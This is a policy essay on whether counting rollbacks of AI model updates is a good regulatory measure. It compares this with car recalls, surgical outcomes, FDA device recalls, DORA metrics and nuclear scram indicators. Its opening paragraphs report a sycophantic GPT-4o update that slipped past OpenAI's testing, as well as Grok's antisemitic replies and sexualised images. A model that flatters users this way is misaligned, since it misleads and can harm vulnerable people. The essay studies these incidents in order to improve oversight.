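The case against OpenAI's testing is stronger than that against Google's. OpenAI knew about the risk, had no release test for it, and launched the update despite its testers' unease. Another automated test might not have changed the outcome, since the company gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' warning. Its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch addresses that decision more directly than its promise of new sycophancy tests.

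OpenAI acted within days and explained the failure more openly than Google or xAI explained theirs. But the version it restored was also sycophantic, so the rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, which limited what it could learn about the harm.

The evidence on whether OpenAI improved is mixed. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The rollback may not have caused the improvement, since OpenAI had also studied its heaviest users and faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

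Some of the original pressures remained. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal. In the same month as the Stanford comparison, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The faulty April update had done well on similar measures of use.

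### Grok: weak testing, fast shutdown, poor follow-up

xAI has not described any test that the July 2025 update passed, so the verdict on its testing rests mainly on Grok's replies questioning the Holocaust two months earlier, after which the company had promised additional checks on prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

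If xAI's explanation of the July failure is right, a simple automated check could have prevented it by comparing the instructions Grok was receiving with the approved text and flagging outdated lines. If Musk was right that the underlying model also contributed, xAI would also have needed to run the updated system on a few hundred old conversations, some of them hateful, and read the replies. That too would have taken little work, and the May incident had given xAI good reason to do it.

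xAI switched off Grok's public replies after 16 hours, much faster than OpenAI completed its rollback. But Grok's replies were public and the abuse built up quickly. The congressional letter says the chatbot repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. The round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI had promised in May should have noticed this well before 16 hours had passed.

The lawmakers asked xAI many of the questions in the table, including what checks it had introduced since May and whether there had been signs of antisemitism before either update. xAI did not answer these questions or name any new test in its public explanation.

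The misuse of Grok's image tools six months later was a different fault rather than a repeat, but it suggests that xAI had not become much more careful about releases in general. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found the tool producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images per hour. Critics quoted in the article called xAI's first remedy, limiting the tool to paying subscribers, "insulting" and "not effective".

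### Do companies improve after a reversal?

Three cases are too few to show whether developers generally learn from reversals. Researchers have studied the same question in the car industry, where recalls are common and US regulators have recorded every safety recall since 1966.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, asked whether companies learn more from voluntary recalls or from those that authorities impose. People may analyse a problem more thoroughly when the decision is their own, and become defensive when it isn't. But an order might shock a complacent company into a serious investigation. They examined how each type of recall affected later recall rates, using all recalls from 1966 to 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States.

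Haunschild and Rhee found that voluntary recalls led to more learning than mandated ones, with learning measured as a fall in later involuntary recalls. They attributed this at least partly to shallower learning after mandated recalls. The effect also differed between carmakers with broad ranges and specialists. A fall in involuntary recalls shows that testing has improved if the company is making better cars, but not if it has only learned to act before the authorities do, although both changes help drivers.

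Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, looked more directly at safety. They followed 27 makes of car, with about 95% of US passenger car sales, from 1995 to 2011. For each make and year, they divided the number of cars recalled by the previous year's sales. They compared changes in this figure with changes in reliability one year later, and with changes in injuries and the number of recalls two years later. They measured reliability using a survey of problems owners had in the first 90 days, and they excluded accidents caused by drivers from the injury figures.

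Larger car recalls preceded better reliability, fewer injuries and fewer later recalls. The reliability scores covered all of a make's new models, including those it had not recalled, which suggests that companies learned lessons that applied beyond the recalled models. Better reliability explained only part of the fall in injuries. Some of the rest may have come from repairing dangerous cars during the recalls, which would not show that companies had learned anything.

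The effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall size, about four times a make's sales in the previous year, was associated with roughly 4 to 7 fewer injuries per million vehicles sold, against an average of about 70. It was also associated with 0.3 to 0.4 fewer recalls, against an average of about seven a year. Brands with a high reputation for quality showed no significant gain in reliability, perhaps because customers forgave them and they faced less pressure to change.

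The statistical method shows that recalls help predict later improvement, but it does not prove that they cause it. A make that has had an unusually bad year will tend to do better afterwards anyway, and the researchers' controls may not remove all of this effect. Kalaignanam and colleagues described recalls as a sign of poor quality assurance. They urged companies to screen products more carefully before sale, and did not recommend more recalls. They combined both views of a reversal by treating a recall as evidence of a failure that companies can learn from.

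### Applying the car evidence to software

Carmakers that shared more plants and designs across their models improved more after a recall, apparently because a lesson from one car applied to others. This finding seems the most likely to carry over to AI, because developers often reuse the same base model, reward signals and safety filters in several products. Correcting a shared component could therefore improve every product that uses it, although a fault in that component could also affect them all.

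The time frame is harder to carry over from cars to AI models. The car researchers could measure reliability a year after a recall because the make was still selling similar cars. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for little more than three months after its rollback. For software that changes weekly, counting updates makes more sense than counting years. A regulator could ask whether the same kind of fault reached users in any of the next ten major updates, and whether the new test caught one before release.

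A developer might learn very little from a cheap, routine rollback. Kalaignanam and colleagues expected less learning from small recalls, which companies can dismiss as aberrations. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an older model, while the average make in the car study recalled roughly 400,000 vehicles a year. But the cause of a problem is easier to find in software, since engineers can run two versions side by side. xAI published the results of its experiments on Grok's instructions within four days.

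Car recalls can result from faults in a car's design or in how the factory built it. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of food recalls, describes earlier findings on learning from recalls as mixed and tries to clarify them by examining production faults alone. A hosted model has no real equivalent of a badly assembled car, because the developer serves the same weights to many users. Lessons about factory quality control may therefore be of little use to AI developers.

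The advantage of voluntary recalls plausibly extends to AI, but this is untested. Anthropic responded to the US government's order on Claude Fable 5 by training a filter against the technique that had prompted the order. Anthropic may have learned only a shallow lesson because it was compelled to act, or the filter may simply have been the right fix for a narrow fault. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) credited regulators with forcing xAI to add restrictions on Grok's images, but later reports found that Grok still produced sexualised images.

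Companies can also get better at responding without making safer products. *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry* (Ni and Huang, 2018) found that carmakers with more past recalls moved faster from discovering a fault to recalling the cars. A developer with many rollbacks might likewise become very good at rolling back while its testing stays as weak as before. To tell whether its products were also getting safer, a regulator would need a measure of quality that did not depend on the developer's decisions to roll back, just as the car researchers had a measure that did not depend on recall decisions. It could get one by running the same behaviour tests on every major update, whether or not the developer later reversed it.

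## Turning events into a rate, and what the rate can show

Two developers can have the same number of reversals even if one released few faulty models and corrected nearly all of them while the other released many and corrected only a few. A regulator that oversees many developers will still be tempted to compare totals, because judging reversals one at a time is slow.

### Why good and bad developers can have the same count

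The expected number of reversals is roughly the product of four quantities:

R = N × e × d × r

N is the number of releases, e is the chance that a release carries an escaped defect, d is the chance that someone finds the defect, and r is the chance that the developer reverses the release once the defect is known. For simplicity, the formula allows at most one escaped defect per release.

Two hypothetical developers have each made 50 releases. Developer A tests well, monitors closely and acts on nearly everything it finds. Developer B is worse at all three.

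| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases (N) | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of an escaped defect (e) | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Chance that someone finds it (d) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chance of reversal once found (r) | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Expected escaped defects | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Expected defects found | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| **Expected reversals (R)** | **1.7** | **1.7** |
| **Expected defects not reversed** | **0.3** | **5.8** |

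Developers A and B have the same expected count, although B leaves about 20 times as many defects in place. Dividing by the number of releases does not distinguish them, because both then have a rate of about 3.4%.

The count is a poor measure of risk here because R rises when e rises, which is bad, but also when d or r rises, which is good. Suppose B keeps its weak tests but brings its monitoring and response up to A's standard. Its expected reversals rise from 1.7 to 6.4, while the defects it leaves in place fall from 5.8 to 1.1. A regulator watching only the count would think B had become almost four times as dangerous. If B instead let its monitoring decline until B found only a quarter of its defects, the count would halve and more defects would stay in place.

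The formula leaves out defects that developers fix without reversing the release. If B promptly fixed every defect it found in releases it did not reverse, it would have about 3.8 defects left, all undiscovered. The formula also leaves out reversals of sound releases, which developers sometimes make because of evidence that later turns out to be wrong. If A did this with 2% of its sound releases, it would expect about one more reversal, and its total would be higher than B's.

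A regulator with a full log of updates would know R and N, but could not work out e or d from the log because it would not include defects that nobody has found.

### Failure and response in hospitals

Nobody has measured e, d and r across AI developers, so we don't know whether they vary separately. Researchers in surgery have studied a similar question by asking whether hospitals with high death rates have more complications or are worse at treating them.

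Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009) studied 84,730 patients who had inpatient general or vascular surgery in 2005–2007, using data from an American College of Surgeons quality improvement programme. They ranked hospitals by overall death rate, adjusted for patients' risks, and divided them into five groups. They then compared how often patients in each group had complications, and how often patients with major complications died.

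| | Hospitals with the lowest death rates | Hospitals with the highest death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Complications were about as common in the best group as in the worst, but patients in the worst group were much more likely to die from them. Multiplying the last two rows suggests that about 3.9% of all patients in the worst group had a major complication and then died. Matching the best group's rate of major complications would have cut that figure only to about 3.5%, while matching its death rate after complications would have cut it to about 2.3%.

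The design probably exaggerates the contrast a little. Deaths after complications are part of the overall death rate, so a hospital with an unlucky run of them was more likely to land in the worst group. But *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) looked at these deaths directly and also found a large difference. In five years of Swiss hospital data on 41,506 patients, the odds of death after a complication were 3.1 times as high in the worst hospital as in the best, after adjustment for measured patient risks.

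Emergency care may be different. *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality* found that low-performing hospitals had more complications and that a larger share of their patients with complications died.

What a count of reversals can show depends on which pattern AI developers follow. If they resemble the hospitals in the American study, their releases are about equally likely to carry a serious fault, and they differ mainly in how well they respond. Ranking developers by fewest reversals would then tend to put the most responsive ones last. If they resemble the trauma hospitals, the weak developers let more faults through and also correct fewer of them. The first weakness raises the count and the second lowers it, as with Developer B, so the count may show no difference between weak and strong developers.

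Hospital researchers also have more complete data than an AI regulator does. Hospitals record deaths whether or not staff noticed the complication in time, but there is no complete record of the faults that AI developers leave in place.

### How better reporting doubled a recall count

A count can also rise because companies report more of what goes wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to consider this in its *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014), which covers fiscal years 2003 to 2012. Over that period, annual recalls rose by 97%, from 604 to 1,190. Recalls in the most serious class, where the device has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, rose from 7 to 57.

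The FDA attributed the rise in recalls largely to better reporting by two groups of companies, rather than to devices becoming much more dangerous. One group was companies that its inspectors had cited for failing to report or document recalls properly. The 364 establishments cited over the decade were less than 2% of registered device firms, but recalls they reported accounted for more than half of the increase. Ann Ferriter, an FDA official, said of a cited company that "it is a wonderful reporter of recalls after that", according to Citeline's *FDA Blames Over-Reporting For Record-High Recall Count In 2013*.

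The other group made radiology equipment. In 2010 the FDA held public meetings about unnecessary radiation from medical scans and errors in radiation treatment, and the national press covered the subject. Radiology recalls then rose from just over 100 a year to about 250. Some companies told the agency they had become more vigilant about reporting. Without these two groups, the total rose by only 27%, from 530 to 671.

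The 27% figure may leave out some real deterioration. Of the firms cited for poor reporting, 97% were also cited for problems with their quality systems, so some of their extra recalls may have reflected worse products. The FDA also had an interest in presenting the increase as a success for its own enforcement. The agency would have needed an independent measure, like the owner surveys in the car study, to settle the question.

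The same report shows how differences in reporting can distort a ranking. American companies made up slightly less than half of registered manufacturers in 2010–2012 but accounted for about 80% of recalls. The FDA's possible explanations included under-reporting by foreign firms, fewer inspections abroad, and foreign firms that had registered but shipped nothing to the United States. A ranking of countries by recalls per manufacturer would have put the United States among the worst, perhaps because its companies reported properly.

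An AI regulator that introduces a reporting duty should therefore expect the number of known reversals to rise for the first few years. It should also expect a jump after it penalises a developer for failing to report, or after a scandal draws attention to one kind of fault.

### What to divide by

Larger industries have more recalls, so a fair comparison divides recalls by some measure of industry size, and the choice of measure can change the result. Fierce Healthcare's *Med device recalls double* reports that US spending on medical devices rose by 112% between 2001 and 2010, slightly more than recalls rose between 2003 and 2012. An FDA official concluded that the rate of recall lagged behind the industry's growth. But the number of devices on the market grew by only 25% between 2008 and 2012, while the FDA's figures imply that annual recalls rose by roughly 40%, so recalls per device increased.

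For AI, the main candidates for the denominator are releases, updates, users and hours of use. Suppose developers C and D each make two reversals in a year. C has a huge number of users and makes many small updates. D has fewer users, but they use its products more heavily, and it releases major versions more often.

| Denominator | Developer C | Developer D | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Major releases** | 2 in 10, or 20% | 2 in 40, or 5% | The numbers are small, and someone must define "major" |
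| **Updates of every kind** | 2 in 1,000, or 0.2% | 2 in 200, or 1% | Developers choose how to divide their work into updates |
| **Users** | 2 for 500 million | 2 for 5 million | One faulty update can reach every user at once |
| **Hours of use** | 2 in 20 billion | 2 in 1 billion | Heavy use lowers the rate even if testing is no better |

C looks four times worse than D per major release, but five times better per update and 100 times better per user. None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things.

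The number of updates is the easiest denominator to inflate, and a developer can inflate it without meaning to mislead anyone. *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) includes Anthropic's statement that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. Most of these were presumably not changes to a released model. Still, if a regulator had divided reversals by code changes, Anthropic's rate could have fallen by more than 90% in four months without any improvement in safety.

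Dividing by the number of users favours large developers. A faulty update leads to one reversal whether it reaches 1 million people or 500 million, but the rate is 500 times lower for the larger audience. Large audiences also find faults sooner, which raises d and may increase the count. The number of users is a better denominator for measuring harm, such as injuries per million users.

Hours of use have a similar problem. The NRC measures reactor scrams against hours of operation, which makes sense because equipment can fail in any hour that a reactor runs. But a fault introduced by a model update is usually there from the first hour, and further use mainly makes it more likely that someone will notice it. Hours work better for dangers that develop after release, such as new methods of misuse.

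Major releases are probably the best denominator for judging pre-release assurance, because each one is a chance for the developer's checks to stop a fault. The regulator should define "major" itself. The definition could include every change to a model's weights and any change to the system prompt or filters that affects how the model handles a listed risk. A definition like this would give developers less room to improve their rates by relabelling releases.

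### How the software industry measures failed changes

Software companies already use a rate of this kind, the change fail rate from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines it as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, usually a rollback or a "hotfix" (a quick repair). A second measure, failed deployment recovery time, is how long a team takes to recover from such a deployment.

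Unlike a count of reversals, the change fail rate includes hotfixes, so a team cannot lower it by patching a fault instead of rolling back. If developers A and B had to count every defect they found, whatever they did next, A would report 1.8 and B 3.8. The order would be correct, but the gap would be understated because B finds only half of its 7.5 defects.

DORA has also had to revise its definitions. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that recovery time used to cover any failure, including a power cut at a data centre, until the researchers limited it in 2023 to failures caused by a change to the software. The rules for counting reversals likewise exclude outages.

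DORA's findings on whether failure rates and recovery times are correlated have also changed. Its first study, in 2014, found no significant correlation between the change fail rate and the other measures, including average recovery time. Its later research found that the best teams did well on all the measures and the worst did poorly on all of them. The later finding resembles the trauma study's, and so suggests the situation in which a count of reversals is least informative.

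DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to a summary by Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, only 8.5% of teams had a change fail rate of 2% or less, 26% were between 8% and 16%, and 39.5% were above 16%. About 21% recovered in under an hour. These are the latest survey figures, because DORA did not run its annual survey in 2026 (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*).

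DX, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work, gives a much lower industry benchmark of 4% in its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*. It also says many organisations' rates rose or fell by three percentage points. The gap between DX's benchmark and DORA's figures is so large that it probably reflects different definitions and methods at least as much as different software. A regulator could not use either source to work out what rate to expect from an AI developer, particularly since most failed software changes have nothing to do with safety.

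Harvey writes that the DORA measures can be used for large language models, but warns against misusing them. Turning a measure into a target encourages teams to game it. Comparing very different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system, can be misleading. Teams should use the measures to improve their own work over time, not to compete with others, and should not rely on a single measure. DORA adds that the measures show what is happening but not why.

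Ranking AI developers by reversal rate would go against nearly all of this advice. It would compare different products by a single number and give companies a reason to compete on that number.

Even good engineering practice can change the rate. Harvey recommends making each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to understand and repair. A developer that split one large update into ten would probably have a lower share of failed updates, even if the same faults reached its users.

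### How little a few events can show

Frontier developers release major updates far less often than software teams deploy code, so their reversal rates are based on very few events. If the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back was one of the model's five major updates in its first year, the reversal rate was 20%.

A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to show the uncertainty in such a figure. It gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result. For one reversal in five updates, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. A developer with a 0.5% chance of reversing each update would have at least one reversal in five updates only about 2.5% of the time, and a developer with a 72% chance would have at most one about as rarely. The single year of GPT-4o updates is therefore too little data to tell whether the process behind them was excellent or terrible.

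A record with no reversals is also weaker evidence of a low reversal rate than it may seem. Suppose a developer has released 20 major updates and reversed none. If each update had a 14% chance of reversal, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no reversals. Dividing three by the number of updates gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the reversal rate, which here is about 15%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the developer would need about 300 updates in a row without a reversal.

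These calculations assume that each update has the same chance of reversal and that the outcome of one does not affect the next, but neither assumption is quite true. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that two successive versions of GPT-4o were sycophantic, which suggests that faults can persist from one version to another. When events cluster like this, the uncertainty is greater than calculated.

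Chance alone can make developers with the same true reversal rate look different in a ranking. If ten developers each made 20 major updates with a true reversal rate of 5%, on average three or four of them would have no reversals. There would also be a better than even chance that at least one had three or more, an observed rate of 15% or higher.

Detecting a real difference between two developers takes far more data. If their true rates were 5% and 10%, a regulator would need about 430 major updates from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At 20 major updates a year from each developer, collecting that many would take more than two decades, and the models released at the start would no longer be in use.

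Hospitals have the same problem. *Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2006) explains that, outside heart surgery, death rates for a single type of operation are unreliable measures of quality because each hospital performs too few. Combining several types of operation gives more statistical power. An AI regulator could likewise combine data on a developer's chat, coding and image products. This makes sense if the same people approve all of them using the same procedures, but it could hide one badly run product among several well-run ones.

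### When a rate is useful

A regulator can learn most from a rate by following one developer over a long period, because the products, the definition of a major update and the people reporting are likely to vary less over time than between companies. Suppose a developer reverses 12 of its 60 major updates over three years, then 3 of 60 over the next three. If the underlying reversal rate had not changed, a difference this large would appear only about 3% of the time.

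The regulator would still have to find out why the rate fell. If the developer had kept up its monitoring, and independent tests also found fewer faults in its new releases, better pre-release assurance would be the likely explanation. If it had cut its monitoring team or started fixing faults without withdrawing the faulty versions, the lower rate might be bad news. The regulator would also need to find the cause of a rising rate, as the device recalls show.

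Comparisons between developers are rarely sound enough for a ranking, but a very large gap can be a good reason to ask questions. If one developer had reversed 20 of 100 major updates and another had reversed none of 100, chance would be an implausible explanation. The regulator should then investigate both developers, including the one with no reversals.

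## Whether counting reversals would discourage them

A developer that knows its regulator is counting reversals might leave a doubtful model in service while it waits for more evidence. US nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in 2000. They count emergency reactor shutdowns, which, like rollbacks, are a sign of trouble and often the right response to it.

### How the NRC counts scrams

A scram stops a reactor's chain reaction by quickly inserting control rods or boron, which absorb neutrons. The reactor's protection system starts one automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. Control-room staff can also start one themselves, which is a manual scram. The NRC's indicator includes both kinds:

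Value = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters ÷ critical hours in those quarters × 7,000

Critical hours are hours when the reactor sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 of them is about a year of operation at 80% availability. The NRC rates a value above 3 as white, above 6 as yellow and above 25 as red. It shows no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a single scram could then push the value over the first threshold.

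A reactor with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours has an indicator value of 2.6, which is green. A fourth scram would raise it to 3.5, which is white and brings an additional inspection. The first three scrams have little consequence for the plant's owner under the scheme, so if the indicator ever made staff hesitate, it would probably be before the fourth.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2009), which the industry group wrote with NRC staff, defines which scrams count. It includes scrams caused by equipment failure, false signals or human error, and those that emergency procedures require. It excludes scrams that are part of planned tests, and manual scrams at 35% power or less that complete a planned shutdown under normal procedures. It also excludes precautionary shutdowns ahead of outside threats such as tornadoes, so shutting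 down early for those does not raise a plant's count.

### The objection to counting manual scrams

Just before the scheme began in April 2000, some industry representatives objected to counting manual scrams, which are rapid reactor shutdowns triggered by operators. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), a notice to reactor owners, reports their concern that counting them could send the wrong message to managers and control-room staff, and that staff might delay a necessary shutdown in an emergency.

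The industry disagreed about how serious this disincentive was. In comments released by the NRC (2000), one commissioner noted that reactor owners and others had discussed the matter at length while the indicators were being developed, and had not expected a meaningful disincentive. The commissioner was reluctant to change the indicators just before their launch, and added that everyone agreed that scrams of either kind indicated challenges to the safety systems.

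The NRC launched the scheme with manual scrams included and invited the industry to propose an alternative. *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (Spector, 2000) reproduces the first draft, which proposed counting the occasions when plant conditions required a rapid shutdown. In principle, staff could not improve that figure by hesitating once those conditions had arisen, but the draft's formula still counted the shutdowns themselves.

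The version that the NRC agreed to test counted any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, by whatever means, if it was complete within 15 minutes of staff or the protection system starting to insert rods or boron. It did not use the word "scram", but it would normally still have counted a manual scram in an emergency.

### What the pilot found

The pilot ran for six months from October 2000 at 21 reactors whose owners had volunteered. The NRC wanted to know whether the replacement would capture the same events, whether owners could report it accurately, and whether it would reduce the risk of unintended consequences without creating new ones. It also compared the results with historical rates and looked at the reporting burden.

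The NRC (2002) reported that the pilot plants had recorded the same eight scrams under both definitions. Its staff then reviewed all 92 scrams the industry reported in 2000 and found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. A simple wording change would have captured six of them. A working group of officials and industry representatives could not find simple wording that would capture the other seven.

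The NRC concluded that the replacement indicator did not resolve the concern about hesitation and would probably make unintended consequences more likely. In March 2002 it announced that it would keep the original indicator, which included manual scrams.

The pilot could not have shown whether counting manual scrams changes behaviour. The NRC continued to assess the volunteers under the existing indicator and set no thresholds for the new one, so control-room staff had the same incentives as before. The test compared two definitions using only eight events.

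The NRC still gives the pilot as its reason for counting manual scrams. The commissioner made a more basic argument, that a scram shows something has upset the plant, whether the staff or the protection system started the scram. If only automatic scrams counted, a plant with frequent upsets could have a perfect record as long as its staff always acted just before the protection system did.

### Did anyone hesitate?

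The NRC wrote that "it has been suggested" that staff might delay a scram to avoid worsening the indicator, but none of these documents identifies a case in which they did.

Later figures are mildly reassuring. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that the average number of scrams per year since 2020 is about half that of the scheme's first five years. Over 25 years, the annual number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that noticeably raise the risk of core damage) fell by about 60%. If staff had often put off necessary shutdowns, scrams might have fallen while precursors stayed level or rose.

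But these are totals for the whole industry, and better equipment could have lowered both figures even if operators at a few plants hesitated to scram manually. A better test would compare manual with automatic scrams before and after 2000, since hesitation should turn some manual scrams into automatic ones, but King's totals do not separate the two.

The nuclear industry seems to have accepted the indicator. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, Riti (2026) argues for abolishing a separate indicator for scrams with complications, partly because the main one already covers every unplanned scram, "manual and automatic". Arguments now tend to be about borderline cases. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2024), for instance, asked for clearer wording on when a manual scram is part of a normal shutdown.

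Delaying a shutdown is less tempting for reactor staff than delaying a rollback would be for an AI developer. If staff wait and conditions get worse, the protection system will scram the reactor anyway, and that scram counts too, so waiting improves the figure only if the problem goes away. Reactor staff also have written procedures that tell them when to shut down. A hosted model has no protection system that restores the previous version when users start to complain, and a developer without agreed triggers has to debate each case. The lack of known hesitation at reactors is therefore only weak evidence that AI developers would not hesitate either.

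### The 72-hour rule

A second NRC indicator gave plants a more obvious reason to wait. It counts unplanned changes of more than 20% of full power, other than scrams, per 7,000 critical hours, and turns white above 6. A power reduction is "unplanned" if it begins less than 72 hours after staff discover an abnormal condition. The Nuclear Energy Institute explains that assessing a problem and preparing and approving a repair typically takes three days. But the guideline applies the 72-hour limit regardless of how much planning takes place, so a reduction that begins after 73 hours is not counted even if little planning was done.

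According to an industry paper in Spector's summary, the NRC was concerned by June 2000 that a plant might try "to live with a problem" until the 72 hours had passed. The agency asked the industry to consider counting every large power change, whatever its cause, and raising the threshold to compensate. A plant would then gain nothing by waiting. The industry worried that either version could lead plants to skip preventive maintenance that required reducing power.

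To test the NRC's idea, the industry collected figures on all power changes above 20% at about half of its reactors from 1996 to 1998. Boiling water reactors averaged about 28 changes each and pressurised water reactors about 12. Many of these changes came from routine work that depends on a reactor's design. Adjusting control rods accounted for 36% of the changes at boiling water reactors, and testing turbine valves accounted for 26% at pressurised water reactors. Counting every change would have been hard to manipulate, but it would have measured reactor design as much as performance.

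The industry recommended keeping the rule. It argued that there was "no firm evidence" that plants were managing the indicator in the way either side feared, and that the existing version correlated strongly with known performance problems. The NRC says the 72-hour rule is still in force.

The rule has led to arguments about when the clock starts. Syrell, in *FAQ 52.1*, describes one at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York in June 2004:

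- **7 June:** Workers took a pump out of service to repair it.
- **10 June:** They found it was unusable. They planned to install a rebuilt pump, and began a second plan in case that failed, which would require a large power cut.
- **13 June:** The rebuilt pump failed its test.
- **15 June:** The plant cut power.

The NRC's resident inspectors treated the failed test as the abnormal condition, which made the power reduction unplanned. The company wanted to count the time from 7 June, or at the latest from when it recognised that it might need the second plan. The NRC agreed with the company, because work on the second plan had begun more than 72 hours before the power reduction.

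Other disputes concern the 20% line. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) describes a sudden power reduction at the Hatch plant that levelled off just short of the line. Staff then set a range of roughly 78% to 82% of full power to allow for xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. The industry argued that the later drift in power should not make the event count. An NRC log of similar questions includes one from the Browns Ferry plant about a run of threadfin shad, a small fish.

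These cases show how much effort companies will put into arguing over a single count, though none shows that anyone delayed a necessary power cut. Measuring time to reversal would lead to the same arguments, since the first credible sign of the GPT-4o fault alone has at least three possible dates.

### What the timing of recalls suggests

Car recalls provide better evidence that companies may time safety decisions to limit the damage to themselves. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee et al., 2022) examined 3,117 recalls in the United States from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% came in clusters. Typically, after about 16 days without a recall, one company announced one, and between seven and eight more followed over the next 34 days. The first recall in a cluster was associated with a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than the penalty for those that followed.

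A carmaker that is ready to announce a recall therefore has a financial reason to wait for a competitor to announce one first. The clusters do not prove that any particular company waited, since several carmakers may buy the same faulty part, or one recall may prompt others to check their own cars. But the pattern fits the view that companies respond to how much a recall will hurt them, even when the law requires them to fix the fault.

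Time to recall is harder to interpret. In *Safety Hazard and Time to Recall*, Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011) analysed more than 500 American toy recalls from 1993 to 2008. They found that the time from a toy's first sale to its recall was related to whether the recall was preventive or a reaction to reported incidents, whether the fault lay in design or manufacturing, and whether the toy company, a distributor or a retailer announced it. Because this time is measured from the first sale, a long delay may mean that nobody had noticed the fault or that somebody had noticed it and hesitated, and only hesitation would be relevant here.

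Neither study compared companies before and after a regulator began to count recalls against them. Ni and Huang did find that carmakers with more past recalls acted faster on new faults. This is some evidence against a discouraging effect, since a company worried about its total might have slowed down.

### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic shows when a count would matter. Suppose a developer suspects a fault and has to decide whether to roll back. Let p be its belief that the fault is real, H the cost to the developer of leaving a real fault in place, and C the cost of reversing. It reverses when

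p × H > C

With H = 100 and C = 20, the developer acts once it thinks the fault is at least 20% likely to be real. Suppose each counted reversal adds a penalty of K = 10, which could be a fine, the time an extra inspection takes, or a worse position in a published table. The developer now waits until p × 100 reaches 30, so it acts at 30%. If the evidence builds slowly, users remain exposed while the developer's belief rises from 20% to 30%.

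A regulator could offset this with a second charge, L, on confirmed faults that a developer left in place. If someone eventually discovers a share q of those faults, the developer reverses when its belief exceeds

(C + K) ÷ (H + q × L)

If every such fault is discovered, setting L to K × H ÷ C, which is 50 here, restores the original 20%. If only half are discovered, L has to be 100.

| Situation | H | C | K | L | Share discovered | Developer acts at |
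|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | – | 20% |
| Reversals counted | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0 | – | 30% |
| Faults left in place also charged | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50 | All | 20% |
| The same, with half discovered | 100 | 20 | 10 | 100 | Half | 20% |
| Cheap rollback, no count | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 2% |
| Cheap rollback, counted | 100 | 2 | 10 | 0 | – | 12% |
| Cheap rollback, both charges | 100 | 2 | 10 | 50 | All | 8% |

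The last three rows are the most worrying. A count raises the threshold for a rollback by half when the rollback is expensive, but sixfold when it is cheap. A flat charge therefore most discourages the cheap, early, precautionary rollbacks that a regulator should most want to keep. The second charge doesn't fully solve this, because the right value of L depends on H and C. A charge of 50 is enough for the expensive rollback, but the cheap one would need 500.

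Many precautionary reversals will turn out to have been unnecessary. If a developer reverses releases that each have a 20% chance of a real fault, about four in five of those reversals will be unnecessary. Reversing can still be sensible if leaving a real fault in place would do enough harm, but in a simple count all five reversals would count against the developer.

The model also starts from the developer's own costs, and a fault may harm users far more than it harms the company. If the total harm to everyone were 400 and reversing still cost 20, the developer ought to act at 5%. Restoring the old 20% threshold would then leave the developer much too slow to act. With K at 10 and every fault discovered, L would have to be 500 to lower the threshold to 5%.

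Counting confirmed faults against developers could also discourage them from confirming faults. A company that stops investigating complaints will have fewer known faults counted against it, so this approach works only if someone else is also looking for faults.

### What developers might do instead

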